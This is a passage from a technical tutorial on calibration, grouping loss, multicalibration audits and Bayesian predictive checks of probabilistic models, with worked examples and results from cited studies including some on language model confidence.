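| Model and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Grouping loss after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet | 82.1% | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ViT B-16, ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
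| ViT B-16, ImageNet-R | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| BART, familiar topics | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Recalibration cut the calibration loss of every network on ImageNet-R to 0.001 or less but left the grouping loss almost unchanged. ConvNeXt Tiny was still overconfident on some groups of images and underconfident on others. The groups seemed to reflect how realistic the images were and what kind of rendition they showed.

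The table also shows why calibration loss is a poor basis for choosing between models that someone plans to recalibrate. On ImageNet-R, ConvNeXt Tiny had a lower calibration loss than ViT B-16 before recalibration, but a higher estimated grouping loss afterward. ViT B-16's true grouping loss may not be lower, though, because the regions may have missed more of its loss than of ConvNeXt Tiny's.

The estimated grouping loss was much larger on unfamiliar data in these experiments. The estimates were at or near zero for the ordinary photographs and familiar topics, but they are lower bounds, so they cannot show that the loss is absent. That would require an upper bound, which the method does not provide.

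*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) applied the estimator to small open language models that answered factual questions. In one test, the researchers asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. The overall reliability curve was close to the diagonal. The curves for American and French people were also satisfactory, but those for Indian and Chinese people were far from the diagonal.

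Recalibration sometimes increased the estimated grouping loss. When LLaMA-7B named the composers of songs, isotonic regression cut the calibration loss from 0.256 to 0.002, but the grouping-loss estimate rose from 0.047 to 0.088, possibly because isotonic regression merges neighboring forecasts, which can put more dissimilar cases together. Chen and colleagues then fitted a separate isotonic regression in each of eight regions, and the estimate fell to 0.009. This method can reduce grouping loss because it uses the input as well as the original forecast. The method had no clear advantage on open-ended questions.

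### When grouping loss affects a decision

Grouping loss matters only if knowing the true probabilities would change the best action, as the umbrella decision showed. Suppose a doctor treats everyone whose forecast is at least 50%, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With the 0.6 risk model, the doctor treats every patient and is right for 60% of them. Someone who knew the true risks would treat only the first half and be right for 90%.

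Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive the smallest loss that a given amount of grouping loss can cause. For a calibrated forecast c at or above the decision threshold t, and with the two mistakes equally costly, accuracy falls short of the best possible by at least

2 × [grouping loss − (1 − c)(c − t)]

or by at least zero if the bracket is negative. For the risk model this is 2 × (0.16 − 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.24, compared with the actual shortfall of 0.30. Because the bound rises with the grouping loss, an underestimate of the grouping loss still gives a valid, though weaker, bound.

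At a threshold of 10%, where missing a cancer is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the bracket is negative. The actual loss is zero because both true risks are above the threshold. A large grouping loss therefore does not always justify the cost of a better model. The same paper suggests comparing the bounds with that cost before fine-tuning a model, and finds that multicalibration is a cheaper alternative.

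### Check calibration within groups

A model is multicalibrated for a chosen collection of groups if its forecasts are calibrated within each one:

P(Y = 1 | forecast = p, input in group g) = p

This must hold for every group g in the collection and every forecast p the model makes in that group. The groups may overlap, so a patient can count as both a woman and a smoker. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 as a standard of fairness.

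The strength of the condition depends on which groups are in the collection. The condition is ordinary calibration if the only group contains everyone, but meeting it would show that each forecast is right for the case at hand if every possible input had its own group.

Real audits fall in between. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), for instance, uses a fixed list of interpretable groups defined by columns in the data.

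To run such an audit, the evaluator chooses the groups in advance and sorts each group's cases into bins by forecast. The evaluator then compares the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of the event in that bin, and looks for the largest gap in any group.

Searching many cells makes false alarms likely. With 20 groups and ten bins, there are 200 cells. If each holds 100 cases with forecasts near 0.6, each gap has a standard deviation of about 0.05 from chance alone, and the largest of 200 independent gaps will typically be about 0.15. To allow for this, the evaluator can use consistency resampling, described earlier, to repeat the whole search on each simulated data set and compare the largest real gap with the largest gap in each simulation. Overlap between groups needs no special treatment, because every simulation uses the same cases.

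An audit can also guide repairs. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe a standard method that repeatedly finds the cell whose correction would lower the Brier score most and replaces its forecasts with the observed frequency. Each correction lowers the score by the cell's share of cases times its squared gap. In the 0.6 risk model, correcting the high-risk half lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.4², from 0.24 to 0.16. The remaining forecasts of 0.6 now have an observed frequency of 0.2, so even an overall calibration check would detect the error. Correcting them lowers the score to the irreducible 0.08.

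Fedorova and colleagues used this method to predict whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, were correct. They first corrected the confidence scores within each topic. After this correction, computer-security answers with confidence between 70% and 80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% for the rest, even though average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

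Fedorova and colleagues chose that example as an illustration, and it rests on fewer than 100 answers, so their results on whole test sets are stronger evidence. On four benchmarks, grouping answers by features of the written reasoning as well as by topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with grouping by topic alone. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the score was 0.184 after overall recalibration, 0.163 with topic groups and 0.139 with both kinds of group. Grouping by reasoning can help even if the reasoning doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, as long as features of the reasoning correlate with errors in the confidence scores.

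Fedorova and colleagues prove that, with this kind of method, adding groups can help only if the new groups reveal errors that the existing ones miss, and even then the final score may not fall.

### Predict the model's losses

An evaluator who does not know which groups to check can train a second model to find them. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies models that predict another model's loss on each input.

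Every probability forecast implies an estimate of its own loss. If an event with a forecast of p has probability p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), or 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6. A second model, called a loss predictor, learns to predict the actual loss from the input and the forecast. Its advantage is how much lower its mean squared error is than that of p(1 − p).

For the Brier score, the actual loss differs from the model's own estimate by

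(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p)

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The factor 1 − 2p is known from the forecast. A loss predictor can therefore have an advantage only if it can tell where y − p tends to be positive or negative, which means finding inputs where the event is more or less common than stated.

The 0.6 risk model illustrates both directions of the result. A high-risk patient always has cancer, so the loss is 0.4² = 0.16. A low-risk patient's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.32. The model's own estimate of its loss is 0.24 for every patient, so a loss predictor that gives 0.16 and 0.32 has an advantage of 0.08², or 0.0064. Splitting patients by whether their predicted loss is below or above 0.24 recovers the two groups that the risk model failed to separate.

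For the converse, suppose an auditor already knows the two groups. The auditor marks high-risk patients −1 and low-risk patients +1, because a forecast above 50% has a smaller expected loss when the event is more common. The average of mark × (1 − 2p) × (y − p) is 0.08. Adding 0.08 times the mark to the risk model's own loss estimate of 0.24 gives exactly the expected loss for each group, 0.16 for high-risk patients and 0.32 for low-risk patients.

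Gollakota and colleagues prove the general version. They multiply each case's y − p by a weight between −1 and 1, which may depend on the input and the forecast. The multicalibration error is the largest average that any permitted weighting produces. If a loss predictor has an advantage of α, the multicalibration error is at least α/2. Conversely, if the average in the previous paragraph is β for some set of marks between −1 and 1, some loss predictor has an advantage of at least β².

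Some yes-or-no classifiers output a forecast probability p and a separate estimate of their own error. If that estimate is clearly better than p(1 − p), the information behind it could also improve the forecasts. If it is no better, it adds little to the forecast, though it may still help during training by identifying inputs that need more data.

### Experiments and a blind spot

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two data sets, about credit-card defaults and a bank's marketing campaign. They trained six kinds of model on each data set and four kinds of loss predictor on each model's losses. They measured multicalibration error as the largest smoothed calibration error in any of 13 or 15 subgroups, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender.

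Loss predictors had a larger advantage on models with larger multicalibration errors. For decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes, the advantage was also larger in subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups.

These results agree with the theorem, but they do not show how well loss prediction finds errors that cancel. The three kinds of model on which loss predictors had a clear advantage were also badly calibrated overall, so the predictors could have gained by correcting ordinary calibration error. To isolate the canceling errors, an evaluator would need to recalibrate the model first.

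The method also cannot detect errors at p = 1/2, where the factor 1 − 2p is zero. A forecast of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so there is no variation in the score to predict. The constant forecast of 0.5 for two inputs with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 passes this audit despite its large grouping loss. A constant forecast of 0.5 for an event that always happens would also pass, although it is miscalibrated.

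Every strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event has one blind spot, a forecast whose loss is the same whether or not the event happens. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several scores with different blind spots. For example, adding 0.5 to the Brier score whenever the event happens moves the blind spot from 0.5 to 0.75. The score stays proper because the forecast does not affect the addition. A forecast of 0.5 then has a loss of 0.75 if the event happens and 0.25 if it does not, so the loss predictor can learn to separate the two inputs.

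### What these audits can miss

An audit can miss a difference even when the data contain it. Suppose two genes each occur independently in half of the patients. The true cancer risk is 100% for patients with exactly one of the genes and 20% for everyone else. Cancer occurs in 60% of patients with the first gene and 60% of those without it, and the same is true of the second. An auditor who checks one gene at a time sees no difference in risk, and a decision tree that chooses one split at a time gains no accuracy from splitting on either gene first. Checking all four combinations of the genes reveals the difference.

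Other differences are not recorded in the data. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado divide the irreducible loss into variation that unrecorded facts would explain and randomness that would remain if those facts were known. In the 0.6 risk model, the low-risk patients contribute an irreducible loss of 0.08. If an unrecorded gene determined which fifth of them had cancer, all of this loss would come from missing information, but no audit of the recorded inputs could detect that.

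Even when an auditor knows the right groups, correction can be less effective if the fitting step leaves out the variable that defines them. In an experiment in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), correction without that variable worked less well and could not fully remove the errors hidden within the groups.

New information can therefore change the result of an audit. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere. The model may be multicalibrated for complicated groups defined by the images but miscalibrated for a simple group defined by patients' medical histories, which its developers never had. When several independent outcomes or labels are available for the same input, an auditor can use them to measure variation in the true probabilities without defining any regions or groups.

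Passing an audit is evidence that forecasts are right for individual cases only to the extent that the auditor could have detected errors. For language models, *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) cautions that neither a low calibration error nor a passed audit establishes that a system is safe for high-stakes use. A failed audit is stronger evidence about the forecasts than a passed one but, like a non-zero calibration error, it does not identify the cause.

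These audits also cannot find the fault in Gopal's fixed model, whose forecasts for single outcomes are already correct.

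## Compare the results with what the model itself expects

A model can also give plenty of weight to the true parameter value and still show a calibration error above zero. In Gopal's converse example, the model is again N(θ, 1) with θ distributed N(0, 1), so its forecast for every outcome is N(0, 2), with a median of 0. This time the true θ is 0.5, only half a standard deviation from the prior mean.

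The real outcomes then follow N(0.5, 1), and only 31% of them fall below the predicted median. With unlimited test data, the average gap over the nine PIT levels from 0.1 to 0.9 is about 0.13. The misspecified model trained on unlimited data from N(0, 2) had an average gap of only about 0.05.

No value of θ would bring the error to zero. Even if θ were 0, the forecast would be centered correctly but have twice the correct variance, so its 90% intervals would contain 98% of the outcomes. Gopal concludes that calibration error would lead people to mistrust a correct model.

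### Two ways to remove the false alarm

Training removes most of the error. After 100 training outcomes, the forecast has a variance of 1.01 and its center is typically about 0.1 from the truth, so the share of new outcomes below the median is typically within about 4 percentage points of 50%. A small error remains in any finite sample. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) gives the example of a normal model with unknown mean and variance, whose forecasts follow a Student's t distribution. This distribution has heavier tails than the true normal distribution and approaches it only as the training data grow. Gopal adds that the distribution over parameters may never narrow to a single setting if several settings fit the data equally well.

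The false alarm also disappears when results are averaged over many draws of θ. For a given θ, the share of outcomes below the predicted median is Φ(−θ). If θ comes from N(0, 1), this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so it averages 50%. But a real test set has only one θ, so an evaluator sees a single share rather than the average.

Programmers use the averaging idea to test statistical software in a method called simulation-based calibration, which Sennhenn-Reulen (2025) describes in *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks*. They draw many parameter values from the starting distribution, simulate a data set from each, fit the model to each data set and compare the fitted distributions with the starting one. This can reveal errors in the code, but it uses only simulated data, so it cannot show whether the model fits real data.

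Another response is to use a weaker test for ensembles. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) tests whether any weighted combination of the members is calibrated, with the same weights for every input. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) lets the weights vary with the input. The same approach would remove the false alarm in Gopal's example, because putting all the weight on θ = 0.5 gives calibrated forecasts. But it can miss a misspecified model. The earlier model with the settings "always heads" and "always tails" would pass on a fair coin, although neither setting could produce the tosses.

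### Simulate a whole test set

Gopal's own solution is a predictive check, which compares the real test set with test sets simulated from the model:

1. Draw one θ from the distribution over parameters. For an ensemble, pick one member at random.
2. Use that θ to simulate an outcome for every input in the test set.
3. Calculate a statistic of the simulated outcomes, such as their average, their variance or the calibration error.
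4. Repeat these steps many times, with a new θ each time.
5. Calculate the statistic for the real outcomes, and find the share of simulated values that are lower.

Gopal uses this share as the p-value. A value near 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces data that resemble the real data on this statistic. If the statistic depends on the forecasts, as calibration error does, it is computed from the averaged forecasts for both the real and the simulated test sets, because nobody knows the true θ for real data.

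In the false-alarm example, the statistic could be the share of outcomes below the predicted median. The simulated shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the observed 31% has a p-value of 0.31 and the model passes.

Consistency resampling, described earlier, also simulates outcomes, but it draws each one separately from the averaged forecast, which amounts to choosing a new θ for every case. The average of 100 outcomes simulated this way has a standard deviation of 0.14. If all 100 share one θ, as Gopal's model assumes, the standard deviation is 1.00.

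Now apply the check to the misspecified case, in which the real data are 100 independent draws from N(0, 2) and the distribution over θ stays at N(0, 1). The table gives means and standard deviations:

| Statistic of 100 outcomes | Simulated from the model | Real data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 ± 1.00 | 0 ± 0.14 | Passes |
| Variance | 1 ± 0.14 | 2 ± 0.28 | Fails |

The average passes because it always lands near the middle of the simulated values, and more test data would not change this. The variance is typically seven standard deviations above its expected value, and a check that accepts the middle 95% of simulated values would reject the model on more than 99% of such test sets.

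Calibration error can also serve as the statistic. With unlimited test data, the smallest calibration error this model can produce for any value of θ is about 0.057, at θ = 0. The real data from N(0, 2) give an error of zero. This would usually count in the model's favor, but here it is evidence against the model because it is below that minimum.

### Choose the statistic

Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, describe a predictive check as three choices: the distribution that generates the simulated data, the statistic, and the real data to compare with the simulated data. The statistic determines which faults a check can find. A constant statistic would find none, and the largest outcome may have almost the same distribution under two different models.

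The choice of statistic also affects what a failure means. Suppose the true θ is 5. The hypothesis class contains N(5, 1), but the distribution N(0, 1) gives values of θ near 5 almost no weight, so the sample average fails the check because of the weights, not the class. The sample variance has the same distribution under every θ, so changing the weights cannot fix a failure on it. Such a failure is therefore evidence that the class does not contain the true distribution.

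Few real models have such a convenient statistic. An evaluator can instead choose several statistics that matter for the intended use, but running many checks raises the chance that a correct model fails at least one.

### Gopal's experiments

Gopal first drew inputs x from N(0, 1), set each outcome to (x − 1)² plus zero-mean normal noise, and removed all training data with x between −1.5 and 0. He then trained an ensemble of 50 neural networks and a separate network with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units. Each pattern of switched-off units, called a mask, acts as one parameter setting.

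He checked the ensemble in two ways. In one, every simulated test set came from a single member. In the other, each input got its own randomly chosen member. The averaged forecasts and the observed calibration error are identical in the two versions, so only the simulations differ. The range in the table is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated calibration errors, which Gopal measures as a sum of squared gaps:

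| Model | p-value, ordinary inputs | Range | p-value, inputs in the gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, new member for each input | 0.088 | 0.002 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| Ensemble, one member per test set | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.197 | 0.396 |
| Dropout, one mask per test set | 0.227 | 0.057 | 0.186 | 1.319 |

In the gap, the real calibration error was larger than every value simulated with a new member for each input. When a single member was used for each test set, the simulated errors varied far more, and the real error was not unusual among them. Gopal also gives an intuitive reason to prefer a shared member. Two images that differ by one pixel should get nearly the same prediction, but drawing a member separately for each image could give them very different ones.

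He then compared five methods on eight standard tabular datasets, with 20 random splits of each. Here a model passed if the observed statistic fell within the middle 95% of the simulated values. The table shows four of the results for dropout. Coverage is the average share of outcomes inside its 95% intervals, and calibration error is the sum of squared gaps over 100 levels:

| Dataset | Coverage | Calibration error | Coverage checks passed | Calibration checks passed |
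|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 59% | 2.0 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Boston housing | 50% | 3.4 | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Red wine quality | 36% | 4.3 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Energy | 97% | 0.6 | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

On the energy data, dropout had a lower calibration error than a rival method that predicts quantiles directly (0.6 against 0.9), but it passed only one calibration check, while the rival passed 13. Dropout's error was lower than its own simulations implied, possibly because it had too much parameter uncertainty. Gopal treats this as a case where selecting models by calibration error would mean choosing a bad one, and the power-plant result as a case where it would mean rejecting a good one. On the wine data, the same forecasts passed every calibration check and failed every coverage check, so the result can depend on which statistic is checked.

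The last experiment used CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. An earlier study by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues had treated the rise in ECE on corrupted images as a failure of the models' uncertainty. Gopal took ensembles and dropout models from that study, recalibrated them on 20% of the uncorrupted test images and checked them on the rest. The table counts the corruptions on which each model passed with ECE as the statistic:

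| Model | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, new member for each image | 16 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Ensemble, one member per test set | 18 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Dropout, one mask per test set | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 14 |

On images with zoom blur, for example, the ECE rose sharply with severity but mostly stayed within the simulated range. With shot noise, a grainy distortion, all three models failed the test at the higher severities. On the uncorrupted images, the ensemble with one member per test set passed only after recalibration.

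### How much a pass is worth

These results support Gopal's point that a rise in ECE does not by itself contradict a model with parameter uncertainty. His stronger conclusion, that the models are better than their ECE suggests, depends on how hard the checks were to pass.

For the simulated data and the images, a model passed unless its p-value was exactly 0 or 1, meaning that the real value fell outside the range of all the simulated ones. With 1,000 simulations, a correct model would fail this test only about once in 500 times, and a wrong model can easily pass. One odd member of a 50-member ensemble supplies 2% of the simulations, which may be enough to stretch the range to include the real value. On images with impulse noise, another grainy distortion, dropout's ECE at the two highest severities exceeded 98% of its simulated values. Dropout passes in both cases under Gopal's rule, but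 a conventional test at the 5% level would reject it.

A model also passes more easily when its uncertainty is very wide. For JPEG compression at the second severity level, the middle 90% of simulated ECE values spanned 0.014 for dropout and 0.005 for the ensemble with one member per test set. Part of dropout's advantage in the image experiment may therefore come from its less specific predictions.

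The problem is clearer if θ in the normal example has a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1, while its true value stays at 0.5. The model's 90% interval for the next outcome then runs from about −165 to 165, although nearly all outcomes lie between −3 and 4. In almost every simulated test set, θ is far from zero, so practically all the outcomes fall on one side of the predicted median. Only 0.4% of simulations put between 31% and 69% of the outcomes below the predicted median. But about half put less than the observed 31% below it, so the p-value is 0.50 and the model passes easily. Gopal warns that p-values can be hard to interpret when the simulated values form several clusters, as they do here.

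To avoid excessive width, he prefers the model with the narrowest range of simulated values among the models that pass. By that rule, the shared-member ensemble beats dropout on the simulated data. The rule is useful for comparing models, but it measures the spread of the chosen statistic, not the width of the forecasts people will use.

A model can also pass this test while its forecasts lose a user money. Suppose someone bets at even odds on whether the next outcome in the false-alarm example will be above or below zero. The forecast gives no reason to prefer either side, but a person who picks "below" wins 31% of the time and would have won 69% of the time by picking "above". The model still passes because its distribution over θ allowed for an error of this size.

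The power-plant results show the same problem with real data. Dropout passed every check, although its 95% intervals contained only 59% of the outcomes. A network that predicted a normal distribution without parameter uncertainty passed fewer checks, 15 of each kind. It would still be the better choice for anyone who needed reliable intervals, because its 95% intervals contained 95% of the outcomes and its mean squared error was almost the same as dropout's (0.048 against 0.046).

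Dropout's low coverage there was within the range that the model allowed, but it was not a typical result, so Gopal is too generous in describing it as "expected by the model". For any one input, a simulated outcome falls inside the model's 95% interval with 95% probability, because the interval comes from the same averaged distribution. Coverage must therefore average 95% over all the simulated test sets, which means the intervals miss 5% of outcomes on average. At 59% coverage they miss 41%, so test sets with coverage that low can make up at most 0.05/0.41, or about 12%, of the simulations.

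Gopal accepts that low calibration error can still be a goal, just as accuracy is. He also grants that an incorrect model may pass every check when the test set is limited. A pass is best read as meaning that the checks found no contradiction between the data and the model's assumptions. Calibration error and proper scores more directly address the separate question of whether the forecasts are good enough to use.

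### Checks that use the data twice

Gopal checked his models on held-out data. Statisticians have more often run predictive checks on the training data. In these posterior predictive checks, they fit the model, simulate new data from the fitted distribution over θ, and compare the simulations with the training data.

The earlier normal model has a starting distribution of N(0, 1) for θ. After training on 100 outcomes with an average of ȳ, it simulates data sets whose averages center on 100ȳ/101, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If ȳ is 0.5, the simulated center is 0.495, and 49% of the simulated averages exceed the real one. Almost any other ȳ of ordinary size would also give a share near 50%, because training has moved the simulations toward the same average that the check compares them with.

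Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2024), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, show that this can hide a serious fault. They fit a normal model to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average doesn't converge as the sample grows. When the average is the statistic, the p-value still converges to 0.5, as it does for normal data.

The problem is less severe for other statistics. If a statistic is independent of the fitted parameters, the ordinary check gives correct p-values in large samples. In the normal model with known variance, the sample variance has this property, so a check based on it would detect data from N(0, 2) even on the training set. For a complicated model, it's hard to know how closely a statistic depends on the fitted parameters.

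*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2006) corrects the p-value while still using the same data to fit and test the model. The evaluator draws many parameter values from the prior distribution, simulates a full data set from each, and calculates the ordinary p-value for each data set. The corrected p-value is the fraction of these p-values that are at or below the one from the real data. If each ordinary p-value needs A simulations, B simulated data sets need A × B simulations.

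The correction gives the right rate of false alarms, but it cannot add information that the original p-value lacks. Moran and colleagues show that, in the Cauchy example, the corrected p-values are uniform for both normal and Cauchy data. The check therefore rejects the wrong model no more often than the right one.

### Hold some data back

A holdout predictive check fits the model to one part of the data and compares simulations from the fitted model with another part. In the Cauchy example, suppose each part has 100 outcomes and the normal model assumes a variance of 1. Under this model, the averages of the two parts should differ by less than about 0.28 in 95% of cases. For the Cauchy data, they differ by more than that about 91% of the time, so the check usually rejects the model. With 10,000 outcomes in each part, it rejects the model about 99% of the time.

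Moran and colleagues prove that if the model is correct and meets standard regularity conditions, the p-values become uniform as the amount of data grows. A test at the 5% level then rejects a correct model about 5% of the time. The proof covers statistics that are approximately normal in large samples, such as averages. For small samples, the guarantee is only approximate. *Goodness of Fit for Bayesian Generative Models with Applications in Population Genetics* (2025) contrasts this with a check that draws θ from the starting distribution without any training. The p-values from that check are exactly uniform if the real θ also comes from the starting distribution.

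In one experiment, Moran and colleagues fitted a regression with 100 inputs to 50 cases. When the model barely restricted the size of its coefficients, it overfitted the data. The holdout check rejected this model, but the ordinary check and two corrected versions did not.

They also fitted topic models to 100,000 *New York Times* articles. A topic model treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word frequencies. For 1,000 further articles, they inferred the topics from half the words in each article and checked the model against the other half. The holdout check began to reject the model beyond 200 topics, but the ordinary check's p-value stayed near 0.5 even with 1,000 topics. In a third experiment, they fitted a linear model to data with nonlinear structure. The holdout check rejected it 63.2% of the time, and the ordinary check rejected it 12.6% of the time.

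The holdout check did not reject topic models with too few topics. Moran and colleagues had seen a similar result with other mixture models, where too few components spread the predictions so widely that the real data no longer looked unusual. Holding data back avoids using the same data to fit and check a model, but a model whose predictions are too spread out can still pass.

### When a split check has little power

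Li and Huggins (2022) independently developed the same method in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* and worked out how often it detects a wrong model. As the data grow, the chance of rejection approaches 100% if the model gets the long-run average of the statistic wrong, but can stay low if it gets only the spread wrong.

Gopal's misspecified model is a case of the second kind when the statistic is the sample average. Let the assumed standard deviation be σ and the true one σ₀. At the 5% level, the rejection rate approaches

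2Φ(−1.96 σ/σ₀)

If the assumed variance is 1 and the true variance is 2, the model fails the check about 17% of the time, however much data there is. If the assumed variance is 2 and the true variance is 1, it fails about 0.6% of the time. A model with too much assumed noise therefore passes more often than a correct model, which fails 5% of the time.

Li and Huggins propose a divided check to overcome this limit. It separates the data into several groups, runs a split check within each one and tests whether the resulting p-values are uniform. If 17% of them fall below 0.05, the evaluator has evidence of a fault, even though most of the individual checks passed. Li and Huggins prove that the divided check keeps the right rate of false alarms for sufficiently regular models if the number of groups grows somewhat more slowly than the square root of the number of cases. Its chance of detecting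 a wrong model approaches 100%, provided the individual p-values remain non-uniform.

Their simulations tested a Poisson model, which assumes that counts have a variance equal to their mean, on counts with a mean of 2 and a variance of 402. When the statistic was the average count, the single split check rejected the model about 90% of the time and did not improve with more data. The divided check's rejection rate approached 100%, and the ordinary check almost never rejected the model. When the statistic was the average of the squared counts, the rejection rates of all three checks approached 100%.

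A better statistic can matter more than a better way of splitting the data. In Gopal's example, a divided check based on the sample average would need tens of thousands of outcomes to reject the model reliably, while a check based on the sample variance detects the fault with 100.

The split should also match the intended use. Li and Huggins recommend using about half the data for fitting in most cases. When data come in groups, such as patients in several hospitals, holding out some patients from every hospital tests the predictions within hospitals, while holding out entire hospitals tests the assumptions about how hospitals differ. For a time series, holding out the latest period tests whether the model can extrapolate.

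### Use nearly all the data

Splitting leaves fewer cases for fitting the model, and the result depends on which cases the evaluator holds out. Leave-one-out checks avoid most of this loss. For each outcome, the evaluator fits the model to all the others and finds the PIT value of the omitted one. The evaluator usually doesn't need to refit the model each time, because reweighting the parameter draws from a single fit gives a good approximation. *Posterior Predictive Checks for Gravitational-wave Populations* (2026) similarly uses reweighting to avoid repeating a computationally demanding analysis for many splits of a catalog of events.

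The fits in a leave-one-out check share almost all their data, so the PIT values are not independent. Tesso and Vehtari prove that this dependence matters in finite samples and grows with the model's complexity. The dependence makes the PIT values of a correct model look more even than independent uniform values would, so standard tests reject too rarely and can miss real faults. Tesso and Vehtari test the PIT values at many separate points and combine the results with a method that tolerates dependence. In their experiments, these tests had much more power than the standard ones.

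### Models without an explicit θ

A predictive check needs a draw of the parameters θ, but a language model that learns from examples in its prompt does not expose a distribution over parameters. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, replace θ with a long data set generated by the model. The model starts with the real examples and generates each new one conditional on all the earlier ones. As the sequence grows, fewer explanations of the task fit it, so a long sequence carries roughly the same information as one parameter setting. The evaluator then uses the sequence to simulate a test set and compares that test set with held-out examples.

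Jesson and colleagues prove that, with infinitely long sequences and under certain conditions, this gives the same p-value as drawing θ directly. One condition is that reordering the examples does not change the probability the model gives to the whole sequence. Real prompts are finite, and they leave the resulting error to future work.

Dutta and Moran extend holdout checks to models that generate data from hidden variables. Such a model usually assumes that these variables follow a simple distribution, often a normal one, but many systems learn a more realistic distribution after training and generate new data from that. In one simulation, the true hidden variables formed two clusters, but the model assumed a single normal distribution. Data generated from the assumed distribution almost always failed the check. Data generated from the learned distribution passed at the rate expected of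 a correct model, even though the normal assumption used in training was still wrong. The check used the overall average as its statistic, so it could have missed faults that leave the average unchanged.

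## Score predictions of several outcomes together

A predictive check needs a well-chosen statistic. An alternative is to apply a proper score to the model's joint prediction, which gives a probability to every combination of several outcomes. This score penalizes Gopal's fixed model for misrepresenting how outcomes depend on one another.

### What a second outcome adds

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drawing that a network labels "rabbit" or "duck" with 50% probability each. People may disagree about the drawing, in which case more labels would leave the forecast at 50%. Or everyone may agree on the label but the network has not learned which one it is, in which case a single label would remove the uncertainty. The forecast is 50% in both cases, so it cannot show whether more data would help.

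A prediction for two people's labels separates the cases. If people disagree at random, each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. If everyone agrees, "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" have 50% each. Dividing a joint probability by the probability of the first label gives the forecast for the second label once the first is known:

P(y₂ | y₁) = P(y₁, y₂) / P(y₁)

After one "rabbit", the forecast for another is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. A joint prediction therefore includes a prediction of how much the model would learn from an outcome.

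Pairs of flips also distinguish the fair coin from the coin of unknown bias. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the other. The difference, 1/12 or about 0.083, is the epistemic term in the variance split. For any repeated yes-or-no outcome, the variance of the probability across parameter settings equals the covariance that the model predicts between two outcomes. Checking that number requires a test of at least two outcomes together.

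### The joint log score

For m inputs, a model with a distribution over parameters predicts

P(y₁, ..., yₘ | x₁, ..., xₘ) = ∫ p(y₁ | x₁, θ) × ... × p(yₘ | xₘ, θ) p(θ) dθ

To predict several outcomes together, an ensemble multiplies each member's probabilities and then averages the products. If one of two members gives an event a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the ensemble's probability that it happens twice is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Averaging first and then multiplying would wrongly treat the outcomes as independent and give 0.25.

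The joint log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the combination that occurred. Its expected value exceeds that of the true process by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = average of [log p\*(y₁, ..., yₘ) − log P(y₁, ..., yₘ)]

where p\* is the true joint probability. D is zero only if the joint prediction is exactly right. Nobody knows p\* for real data, but that term is the same for every model, so the difference between two models' joint log scores estimates the difference between their divergences. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, use a different baseline, the prediction that perfect Bayesian inference would make from the training data. It ranks models in the same order.

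The score detects the flaw in the earlier model with the settings "always heads" and "always tails". That model assigns zero probability to getting one head and one tail, so its score becomes infinite the first time a fair coin produces such a pair.

### The normal example, scored in pairs

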